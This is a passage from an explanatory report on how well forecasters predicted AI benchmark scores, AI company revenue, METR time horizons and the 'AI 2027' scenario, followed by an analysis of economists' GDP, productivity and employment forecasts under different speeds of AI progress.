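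The survey also covered events. OpenAI rated how dangerous its models were in four areas, and respondents estimated the chance that each rating would rise during 2025. The median answers were 60% for cyberattacks, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings, which gives the median forecasts a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. The fourth area was persuasion, which OpenAI removed from its framework in April, so that forecast can't be scored. The ratings depended on OpenAI's decisions as well as on what its models could do, so respondents had to predict both.

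Some respondents gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. About 87% of the ranges for SWE-bench Verified contained it, compared with 70% for Cybench and 58% for revenue. Respondents were therefore further off on revenue than on any benchmark, and also overconfident.

Ajeya Cotra, who finished third in the survey, made the same two errors as the other respondents. She wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmark scores and much too pessimistic about revenue, and noted that people usually expect the opposite.

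### Why the revenue forecast was so low

Respondents may have misread the question and forecast the money earned during 2025 rather than the annualized figure at the end of it. If revenue grew smoothly from an annualized $6.4 billion to $30.4 billion, the companies earned about $15.4 billion over the year, close to the median forecast of $16 billion. But few people would have foreseen such growth, and the respondents' written explanations suggest that few misread the question. Of the 33 explanations Epoch looked at, nine clearly referred to annualized revenue, two clearly referred to the full year, and the rest were too vague to tell.

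An outdated starting figure was a bigger problem. The survey told respondents that the three companies' combined annualized revenue was $4.7 billion, but the OpenAI part dated from August 2024, and the true total was $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the figure respondents were given. If they had applied the same growth to the true total, they would have forecast about $22 billion, which removes around 40% of the error.

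The rest of the error came from underestimating revenue growth. Many respondents assumed revenue would keep doubling or tripling each year, but it grew by a factor of 4.8. Epoch considers this the main reason for the miss.

The sum also lacked most of the conditions that make totals easy to forecast. OpenAI accounted for about 86% of it at the start of the year and only two other companies made up the rest, so errors in the parts had little chance to cancel out. OpenAI's revenue grew to about $20 billion, 3.6 times its starting level. The other two companies' combined revenue grew from about $0.9 billion to $10 billion, which raised their share of the total from a seventh to a third. If they had grown only as fast as OpenAI, the total would have reached about $23 billion. So roughly half of the gap between forecast and outcome came from a small part that grew unusually fast, as AI hardware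 did in Taiwan's GDP.

Later forecasters still missed, though by less. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts by superforecasters, AI experts, company leaders and the public, as well as Todd's own. The forecasts included *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario of how AI might surpass people by the end of 2027.

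| Forecaster | Annualized revenue of | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest respondents | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | OpenAI, 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | the largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion | about $65 billion |
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
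| Todd | the leading AI companies, end of 2026 | $225 billion | not yet known |

*AI 2027*'s figure for September 2026 was about 40% too low, although many readers had thought the forecast absurdly aggressive. The company in the lead had also changed, from OpenAI to Anthropic. Todd's own median for the end of 2026 may be the only one in the table that turns out too high.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

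The AI Digest respondents were self-selected. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, has tried to do better with the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. Since June 2025 it has sent new questions every month to about 340 experts, including computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people who work in the AI industry. The same questions go to 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the project's white paper, reports that most of the superforecasters earned the title in the IARPA tournament and the others on a public forecasting site.

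Panelists usually give a median and a range for a number at the end of 2026, 2030 or 2040. For questions with no official measure, such as whether general AI exists, they predict what a majority of the panel will say later. These predictions are easy to misread, because someone who expects 55% of voters to choose a candidate may be almost certain that the candidate will win. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* (2025) pointed out that the Institute had reported predicted vote shares for three scenarios of AI progress as the probabilities of those scenarios, and the Institute corrected the wording.

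Most of the panel's questions are still open, but AI has already reached or passed several forecasts for the end of 2026:

| Target | Panel's forecast | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | below 32% for most panelists | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems, end of 2026 | 14% (median expert) | at least 33% around the start of 2026 |
| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 hours (superforecasters), 3 hours (public) | 3.1 hours on May 8, 2026 |
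| Share of work done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% | 5.7% |

The last row is the closest in the table to an economic total, because it adds up the work of millions of people. Panelists had seen a figure of about 4.1% for late 2024, so they were in effect forecasting no change, and the outcome was more than a third higher. In percentage terms, this miss was smaller than those for mathematics and programming. The share still had some of the advantages of a total, since most people don't change how they work in a single year.

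A few problems can change a benchmark score a lot, as happened with LiveCodeBench Pro. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years early. But the set had only 15 hard problems, so 14% means two solved and 33% means five. One reader noted that the four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 added two to what AI models could collectively solve. The experts' forecast was still far too low. Todd gives 53% as the best score at the end of 2025.

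Forecasts of scores on the FrontierMath benchmark show that the same target can be easy for some forecasters and hard for others. Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest respondents gave a median forecast of 40% for the end of that year, which was right. Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and forecast 32% for the end of 2026, a year further out, and was still more optimistic than most of its members. The panel had several more months of evidence than the AI Digest respondents and more prestige, but its forecasts were much worse. Todd attributes part of the error to a simple mistake about how scores grow. If a score doubles at regular intervals, it goes from 2% to 4%, 8%, 16% and 32%. Someone who sees the first step and assumes the score will keep rising by two points expects 10% instead of 32%.

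The panel has since raised its forecasts of AI's importance. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, on which credit cards are a 7 and the rise of humans is a 10. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the average rating rose by 0.20 levels among experts and 0.39 among superforecasters, who had started lower.

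### The METR time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that they can complete. Its staff give a model many software tasks and record how long a skilled person needs for each. They then fit a curve in which longer tasks have worse odds:

odds of success = (*h* ÷ *t*)^*b*

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, and *b* is how sharply the model's success falls as tasks get longer. *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the odds of success are even. The 80% horizon is always shorter, because an 80% chance of success means odds of four to one. If *h* is 12 hours and *b* is 1, for example, the 80% horizon is 3 hours. These hours are the time a person would need, and the model may finish in minutes.

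Forecasters favored the horizon because its steady exponential growth let them extend the trend, as they would for the cost of solar panels, but they disagreed about which trend to extend. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimated that the horizon had historically doubled every 210 days, but every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. Over 18 months, the horizon would grow about 6-fold at the slowest of these rates and about 17-fold at the fastest.

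Some forecasts of the 50% horizon were too high. Greenblatt saw fairly good reasons to think it might reach eight hours by August 2025, but even in January 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, was at about five hours.

Other forecasts were too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes forecasting in January that the time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance of between 15 and 40 hours. The older trend implied a little under 20 hours, and Cotra added a few in case the recent speed-up was real. Within weeks METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. By March Cotra, who now works at METR, thought over 100 hours was more likely. A rise from 5 hours to 24 in a year needs a doubling about every five months, and a rise to 100 needs one about every twelve weeks, so a fairly small difference in the doubling time produces a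 fourfold difference in the result.

METR may not be able to tell who was right. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% range of 5 to 66 hours, which contains both ends of Cotra's original range. The test had only 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. For the longest tasks, METR's staff had often guessed how long a person would need instead of measuring it. In November, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also describes these abilities as "getting harder to measure".

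The time horizon is also an uneven measure of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI systems. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This would lead one to expect slower growth in the horizon once models passed 30 minutes. Growth sped up instead, so the models' underlying progress in 2025 was probably faster than the chart suggests.

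A larger dispute is over how the horizon relates to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the horizon with what OpenAI and Google have published about their own researchers' use of AI. Extending METR's trend gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models of September 2026. On real research tasks, the 80% horizon was about 12 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. Naam thinks benchmarks leave out most of the mess of real work because their designers choose tasks with clear right answers.

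Naam lists three objections: the index used to extend METR's trend may be a poor guide, Anthropic may be well ahead of both companies, and some of the real tasks may have been impossible for anyone. These could narrow the gap of more than a hundredfold, but probably not close it. METR's own update also supports Naam's conclusion. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models asked to design new tests of AI produced none that METR's staff considered useful. The trend may be good for forecasting the next point on METR's chart but bad for forecasting how much research AI will do.

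### Grading "AI 2027"

*AI 2027* contains enough dated numbers for its authors to grade it by comparing how fast each quantity moved with how fast the scenario predicted it would move. For example, the scenario predicted that the most valuable AI company would be worth $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI was valued at $300 billion at publication and reached $500 billion by October, after six months, so its valuation rose at about a third of the predicted pace.

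In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that overall progress ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The scenario had scores on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model fell far short, at 74.5%. Revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario. As with the old lists of inventions, the result depends on the method of counting. Averaging over types of prediction gave 58% to 66%, while averaging over individual predictions gave 75%.

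The scenario has two predicted curves for METR's 80% horizon because its published chart contained an error. The horizon grew at 0.66 times the pace of the published curve and 1.04 times the pace of the corrected curve, which is the one the scenario's model should have produced. Grading against the corrected curve is the more sympathetic choice.

New data raised the estimate. By July 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo put the pace at about 75% of the scenario's, and in August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70% to 90%. Lifland and Kokotajlo have an interest in grading their own scenario kindly, but Todd also ranks it among the most accurate forecasts. They wrote about 2027 because they considered it the single most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later, so a pace below 100% is roughly what they should have expected.

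Their forecasts of dates have been much less stable than these quantities. One milestone is an AI so good at programming that a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using it. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for this was late 2029. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved it to mid-2028, partly because Kokotajlo had cut the assumed doubling time of METR's horizon from 5.5 months to 4. By August his median was November 2027, while Lifland's median was January 2030, using the same model and much the same data.

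In November METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the increase. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%, even in the most aggressive version of their model. They all now expect an AI that could replace a company's whole research staff to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given a 50% chance of that happening before 2029.

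This revision rests mostly on one estimate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR had no decisive evidence of the cause. Anthropic redacted much of the report, so outsiders cannot check the strongest evidence. A forecast that can move by a year or more because of one such document should have wide error bars, and Lifland's August range for the programming milestone was wide, from June 2027 to October 2070.

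### A discovery expected in 2054

According to premise 1, inventions and discoveries are the hardest things to forecast, and one such forecast can now be checked. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences answered a survey about when AI would reach various milestones. According to Todd, their median date for AI to solve an important open problem in mathematics was about 2054. The survey question referred to something like the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems for which a foundation offers a million dollars each. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of these, on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. By October, AI had solved hundreds of less famous open problems.

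The researchers' median forecast looked 30 years ahead and was about 28 years too late. Under the 30% rule that Mullins used for older predictions, it would have counted as a success only if the discovery had come between 2045 and 2063. This is one event, but it is unusual, because the memorable failures in technology forecasting tend to be things such as household robots or cures for cancer that arrived late or never.

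Other forecasters did better, but still not well. The median expert on the LEAP panel gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040, and a quarter of the experts gave 30% or less. Todd gave a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted rapid progress of this kind, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

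Todd had expected a wide gap between difficult problems with known answers, such as those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new idea. This was reasonable but turned out to be wrong in mathematics, where AI solved the open problem in the same month that it reached 94% on the benchmark. Naam's data suggest that a comparable gap between benchmarks and real research exists in software and AI development. Even a perfect forecast of FrontierMath scores would not have shown whether mathematics had such a gap.

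### Whether one surprise explains the misses

Todd thinks many of the low forecasts had the same cause. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether it would continue at the faster rate or return to the old one. Todd, like Cotra, often chose a number between what the two rates implied, but the faster trend continued. By the end of 2025 Todd was following the faster trend, and the forecasts made after that were more accurate.

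If this is right, the misses on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro, METR's horizon and the open mathematics problem are largely the same mistake. All four involve work whose results a computer or a mathematician can check. AI companies train their models by rewarding them for correct answers, which works best when answers are quick to check.

But the faster trend can't explain everything. Forecasters had been underestimating benchmark scores since at least 2021, as Steinhardt's contest showed. The AI Digest respondents faced the same uncertainty about the trend as everyone else, but their benchmark forecasts were mostly good. Their revenue forecast was still far too low, so something besides the models' abilities must have surprised them, probably how fast businesses started paying for the models. Even a forecaster who knew all five benchmark scores in advance could not have worked out the revenue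 from them.

Other forecasts were too high. Respondents overestimated AI's scores on SWE-bench Verified and greatly overestimated public concern about AI, and *AI 2027* forecast a faster rise in valuations than occurred. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which tracks prominent public predictions, had settled five by September 2026. Only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 came true. The other four were too bold, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

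The ledger's editors look for the loudest predictions, which tend to be the most extreme, so their tally is weak evidence about forecasters in general. Todd agrees that company leaders were too optimistic, but only by a little. Todd estimates that what they said would take six months took six to 18.

Meanwhile, Todd and most other forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right.

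## Forecasts of GDP and jobs under advanced AI

Premise 4 is that totals will stay predictable as AI advances. Forecasters who expected AI to have no large effect on GDP have been right so far, but AI cannot yet do most of people's work. Most economists expect US growth to stay near its usual rate through 2030, and to be less than one percentage point higher if AI advances very quickly. Yet published estimates of how much AI will add to growth differ by a factor of several hundred, largely because they make different assumptions about how much work AI will take over.

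### Three versions of 2030

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed five groups between October 2025 and February 2026: 69 economists, 27 people at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours to complete on average, and only about 3% of the 4,866 invited experts finished it. The economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers gave extra weight to experienced and North American respondents. This weighting can't correct for economists who took part because they had unusual views about AI.

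The researchers described three levels that AI might reach by the end of 2030:

| | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software work | about half of the jobs that take a person 8 hours | almost all jobs of up to 5 days | better than any human freelancer |
| Research | good literature reviews, few new ideas | fast but incremental advances, with human assistants | years of research in days, weeks or months |
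| Household robots | load a dishwasher in some homes, more slowly than most people | do it in any US home as fast as most people | do it in any home in the world, and fix the plumbing |
| Economists' average probability | 39% | 47% | 14% |

The scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as a professional, not how widely people use it. Respondents estimated the chance that each scenario would be the one an expert panel picked most often in 2030. They then forecast growth and other economic totals under each scenario and "unconditionally", meaning based on everything they believed about AI and the world.

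An unconditional forecast should be an average of the forecasts for the three scenarios, weighted by their probabilities:

implied forecast = sum over scenarios of (probability × forecast in that scenario)

Economists' median forecasts for annual growth to 2030 were 2.0% under slow progress, 2.6% under moderate progress and 3.3% under rapid progress. Weighting these by 0.39, 0.47 and 0.14 gives about 2.5%, which was also their median unconditional forecast.

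Individual answers were sometimes less consistent. The researchers flagged seven kinds of odd answer and asked the experts and superforecasters, but not the public, to review theirs. They flagged growth forecasts outside the range from −2% to 30%, for example, and forecasts in which faster AI progress raised a quantity by 2030 but lowered it by 2050. They dropped answers only when a person's unconditional forecast remained outside the range of their three scenario forecasts. Someone who expects 2%, 2.5% and 4% in the three scenarios can't consistently expect 5% overall. The check against the formula above was very loose, flagging a forecast of 2.5% only if the scenario answers implied growth above 15% or below −10%. These checks lowered economists' rapid-scenario forecast for 2030 from 3.5% to 3.3% and left their unconditional forecast unchanged.

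The median forecasts of annual GDP growth, with both kinds of AI professional combined as "AI experts", were:

| Group | 2025–2029, unconditional | 2025–2029, rapid AI | 2045–2049, unconditional | 2045–2049, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

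The economists' 2.5% was already higher than eight of nine forecasts by governments, banks and other institutions, which were mostly about 2%. Growth in their rapid scenario is still within the historical range, since US growth averaged about 4.1% from 1951 to 1973.

There is a lot of uncertainty around the median forecasts. The researchers fitted a probability curve to each economist's low, middle and high forecasts and pooled the curves. The middle 80% of the pooled curve for annual growth to 2030 runs from 0.7% to 4.6% with no scenario assumed, and from 1.2% to 6.4% in the rapid scenario. Growth of 4% a year would fall within both ranges, so it would not show which scenario had come about.

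Economists expected a larger effect on jobs. The labor force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6% at the start of 2025. The economists' median forecast for 2050 was 58.3% unconditionally, 59.2% in the slow scenario and 55.0% in the rapid one. The 4.2-point gap between slow and rapid progress equals about 11 million people today. The pooled range for 2050 in the rapid scenario runs from 45% to 65%. Yet economists expected unemployment of only 6% in that scenario, because people who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed. An unemployment forecast could therefore be accurate even if millions of people left the workforce.

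*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same survey, gives the economists' reasons for expecting capable AI to change growth so little. In their written explanations, they pointed to the decades it took electricity, cars and personal computers to raise productivity. They also cited an aging population, trade wars and the years it takes to build power plants and data centers.

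### Disagreement about AI or about economics

Better forecasts of AI would bring economists' growth forecasts together if economists disagree mainly about how AI will develop, but would help much less if they disagree about what capable AI would do to the economy.

Karger and colleagues tried to find out by splitting the variance of the economists' pooled growth forecasts for 2030 into four parts:

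| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Economists' disagreement about growth at a given level of AI added about 50 times as much variance to the growth forecasts as their disagreement about the pace of AI progress. Both added much less than each economist's own uncertainty. For participation in 2050, disagreement about AI's effects accounted for 39.7% of the variance and disagreement about its pace for 0.2%.

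Tom Cunningham, an economist who has compared many published growth forecasts, reached the opposite conclusion. Karger and colleagues quote him as writing that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". On this view, people who expect explosive growth and people who expect almost none would mostly agree about growth if they expected the same AI.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. The last row of the table depends on two quantities:

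variance from disagreement about pace = (growth with rapid AI − growth otherwise)² × (variance of the probabilities that economists give to rapid AI)

The economists expected rapid AI to add only about one point to growth, so even if one thinks rapid progress very unlikely and another thinks it quite likely, their growth forecasts will be similar. If rapid AI added about seven points instead and nothing else changed, disagreement about the pace of AI would matter as much as disagreement about its effect on growth. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary forecasters who expect growth of 6% and 8% under rapid AI and about 2% otherwise. One gives rapid AI a 10% chance and the other 40%. Here, disagreement about pace contributes 11% of the variance and disagreement about growth within a scenario only 3%.

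So Karger and colleagues' result holds for a group whose members mostly think that rapid AI would add little to growth. Cunningham's comparison includes models in which AI automates nearly all work and growth rises by tens of percentage points, and in those models the pace of AI matters a great deal. The rapid scenario also has no upper limit, so two people may both choose it while one imagines much more powerful AI than the other. The calculation counts any resulting difference in their forecasts as a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues accept this criticism but think the effect is small, because respondents who departed from the scenario descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by expecting faster progress in thinking tasks than in robotics.

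In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes more of the dispute to economics, arguing that economists take bottlenecks in production much more seriously than AI researchers and company leaders do. This is consistent with the survey, in which AI experts forecast 5.3% growth for the late 2040s in the rapid scenario and economists forecast 3.5%.

### How similar formulas give 0.07% and 30%

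AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) puts published forecasts of the extra annual growth from AI at between 0.1% and 30%. If growth would otherwise be 2%, the economy would be 23% larger after ten years in the first case and 16 times as large in the second. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, lists 14 such forecasts with their main assumptions, and many of the lower ones use the same simple multiplication:

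gain in productivity = share of the economy's work that AI affects × average saving on that work

This is Hulten's theorem applied to tasks instead of firms. Daron Acemoglu, an economist who won the Nobel Prize, estimated in 2024 that AI could help with 20% of US tasks and that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those within ten years. That leaves 4.6% of tasks. Acemoglu assumed a saving of 27% on labor costs, or about 15% of total costs, since wages are only part of them. The result is a gain of 0.7% over ten years, or 0.07% a year. Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek used the same multiplication in 2023 and got a gain 25 times as large:

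| Estimate | Share of work affected | Saving or gain on that work | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu (2024) | 4.6% of tasks | about 15% | 0.7% over ten years |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model (2025) | about 10% of GDP | 25% at first, rising to 40% | 1.5% by 2035, 3.7% by 2075 |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek (2023) | 60% of the economy | 30% | 18% over ten years |

The estimates differ mainly in the first column. Baily and colleagues assumed that all office and professional work would gain from AI, while Acemoglu counted only tasks that firms would soon find it profitable to hand over to AI. The Penn Wharton model starts with 40% of GDP exposed to AI but applies the same 23% limit as Acemoglu. It also leaves out new products and quality improvements. Aghion and Bunel applied Acemoglu's formula with their own reading of the research on each input and got 0.68 points a year, almost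 ten times Acemoglu's figure.

OECD economists estimated in 2024 that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to US productivity growth. They assumed a cost saving of 30%, similar to Acemoglu's 27%, so most of the difference between their estimates and his comes from other assumptions. They combined estimates of how many firms will use AI with a model in which cheaper production in one industry lowers costs in others. They then reduced the result to account for Baumol's cost disease, the shift of spending toward industries where productivity grows slowly.

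In all these calculations AI provides a gain that eventually runs out. The Penn Wharton model's boost to growth peaks at 0.2 points in 2032 and then shrinks, because firms have by then automated most of the tasks on the list. Explosive growth needs a different assumption, which standard growth theory also allows:

output growth = technology growth + *s* × growth in machines + (1 − *s*) × growth in workers

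Here *s* is the share of the economy's production that comes from machines rather than people, measured by income. Firms buy machines out of what the economy produces, so in the long run the stock of machines grows about as fast as output. Putting that into the equation gives

long-run growth = technology growth ÷ (1 − *s*) + growth in workers

With technology growth of 1.2% a year and growth in workers of 0.4%:

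| Share of production from machines (*s*) | Long-run growth a year |
|---|---|
| 40% | 2.4% |
| 60% | 3.4% |
| 80% | 6.4% |
| 95% | 24.4% |

When *s* is 40%, roughly today's share, the formula gives about today's growth, and at 60% it gives about what economists expect under rapid AI. As *s* approaches 100%, growth has no upper limit, because the economy can then make more of everything it needs for production, including substitutes for workers. A small difference in *s* affects growth far more near the top of the range than near the bottom.

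The formula leaves out two opposing effects. If the remaining human tasks are weak links, people spend a growing share of their income on them, and *s* stays well below 100% even when machines do most tasks. Coey notes that Jones and Tonetti, whose model works this way, expect AI to make output only 4% higher by 2040. But AI might also do research and speed up technology growth, which in some models makes growth accelerate without limit.

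Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments about explosive growth in 2024. According to Karger and colleagues, they put the chance of it happening by 2100 at about 50% if someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labor, so the overall chance must be lower. In 2025, Erdil, Besiroglu and others at Epoch published GATE, a model in which more computing power lets AI take over more and more tasks. With the default settings, world output in the model is growing by 30% a year by 2035.

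GATE calculates what an ideal planner would do rather than what companies will do. In the model, the best level of AI investment in 2025 was about $25 trillion. Karger and colleagues cite Epoch's figure of $448 billion for capital spending by five of the largest technology companies that year, less than a fiftieth of the model's figure. Erdil has said their own forecast for US growth over the next ten years is well below the model's.

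In a similar model by Korinek and Donghyun Suh, growth is 18% and wages fall by about 85% if AI automates all work within 20 years. Everyone still has a job in the model, so an accurate employment forecast would miss the main change in workers' lives.

### The economy in 2026

The official figures so far are much closer to the low estimates. The closest official measure of AI's effect is labor productivity, or output per hour worked, though many other things affect it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gave the first estimate of productivity growth over the year to the third quarter of 2026, and the Bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) raised it to 2.4% in December.

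Karger and colleagues had asked for forecasts of the same quantity. For average growth between 2025 and 2029, the median economist expected 2.0% a year unconditionally and under slow progress, 2.5% under moderate progress and 3.2% under rapid progress. The first official estimate therefore pointed to slow progress, and the revised one, a few weeks later, to moderate progress. The latest quarter alone is not a useful guide to the pace of progress. Productivity in that quarter grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the first estimate, reported in Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), and 4.9% after the revision, the fastest since 2020.

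Productivity growth is steadier when averaged over a longer period. It has been 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019 and 2.2% since 1947. Growth has therefore only returned to about its long-run average, and the period began three years before ChatGPT appeared. The rise in output is mostly in services, since manufacturing productivity fell slightly over the past year.

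Workers' share of output fell to 52.7% in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The economists in the survey had expected a gradual fall from 55.5% in 2025 to 54.3% in 2030, or to 52.0% if AI progressed rapidly. If the two measures are comparable, the share is already below the 54.3% forecast for 2030. But it has been declining slowly since around 2000, so AI may not be the cause.

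The evidence on jobs is mixed. Karger and colleagues summarize four studies:

- Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of US workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to others after generative AI spread.
- Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar decline among young workers in Denmark, but it was not strongly linked to whether their employers used AI.
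- A 2026 study found that employment in highly exposed sectors had lagged the rest of the US economy since late 2022, but wages there had not fallen.
- A 2025 study found that the mix of occupations across the US economy had stayed broadly stable.

The Danish result is a serious objection to the claim that AI caused the decline in young people's jobs, since one would expect a larger decline at firms that use AI. A general slowdown in hiring could produce the same pattern. But a stable mix of occupations is weak evidence against an effect, because workers in their early twenties are a small part of the workforce and a large fall in their employment would barely change the total.

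In July 2026, economists including Acemoglu and Brynjolfsson, who had disagreed about AI's effect on productivity, signed a joint statement. According to Fortune (2026), Brynjolfsson said in the statement that AI was advancing "far faster than our understanding of the economic implications". His group now tracks 4.6 million workers in more than 730 occupations in near-real time, using payroll data from ADP. Such tracking should reveal changes in particular occupations long before they show up in national employment.

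### Two readings of 2.5%

The survey's unconditional forecasts ranged only from 2.4% to 2.5% across all the groups, which might reflect sound use of history. Forecasts close to the long-run average are hard to beat more than 18 months ahead, and income per person has grown by about 2% a year through a series of major inventions. New technology also takes time to adopt, and most of the buildings, machines and workers of 2030 already exist.

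Alternatively, the 2.5% forecast might combine very different futures, one of them unprecedented. The survey asked for medians, which hardly change with unlikely extremes. Suppose a forecaster gives an 86% chance to growth of around 2.3%, with the usual uncertainty, and a 14% chance to growth of 20%. The median is about 2.6% and the average is 4.8%. If the extreme case were 30% instead, the median would stay the same, but the average would rise to 6.2%. Forecasters who give explosive growth a fairly low probability can therefore report the same median as those who think it impossible.

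The economists' other answers show that few of them think this way. Anyone who gives a 14% chance to growth of 20% should also give at least a 10% chance to growth near 20% or above. But the median economist gave only a 10% chance to growth above 4.0%, or above 5.5% under rapid progress. They do expect AI that beats people at most tasks to leave the growth rate within its historical range.

Nobody can check that belief against a past case, because electricity and computers replaced only some kinds of work, and AI in the rapid scenario can replace most of them. The survey also displayed past growth next to the question, which Karger and colleagues think may have pulled forecasts toward past rates. Some respondents with high forecasts argued that GDP might stop being a meaningful measure with very advanced AI. The researchers told respondents to enter −100% if they thought human economic activity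 would end.

In February 2026, the LEAP panel answered a shorter version of the original survey. Its median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the original, but still expected growth of 2.5%. The panels had different members, so the difference may not be due only to economists changing their minds. If rapid AI progress adds just one percentage point to growth, doubling its probability should raise the growth forecast by only 0.1 points. Such a small effect is consistent with the unchanged growth forecast, but it also means that these forecasts contain very little information about what economists expect of AI. The panel's 51 computer scientists, whom the original survey did not include as a group, gave a median of 5.0% for growth to 2030 under rapid progress, and a quarter of them expected 9.3% or more.

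The historical reading is better supported for growth to 2030 than for the late 2040s. The time needed to build power plants and reorganize firms could limit growth over five years, but it can't explain a forecast of 3.5% growth twenty years after AI overtakes people at most tasks. Only lasting bottlenecks could explain that forecast, and economists can't yet know which ones will last.

GDP growth to 2030 won't settle the question by itself, because the economists' forecasts with and without rapid AI differ by 0.8 percentage points, which is the average error of CBO's five-year growth forecasts. Other quantities differ much more between the scenarios. The median economist expected AI to assist with 8% of work hours in 2030 under slow progress and 24% under rapid progress. The forecast share of US electricity used by AI was 2.3% in the slow scenario and 7.4% in the rapid one.

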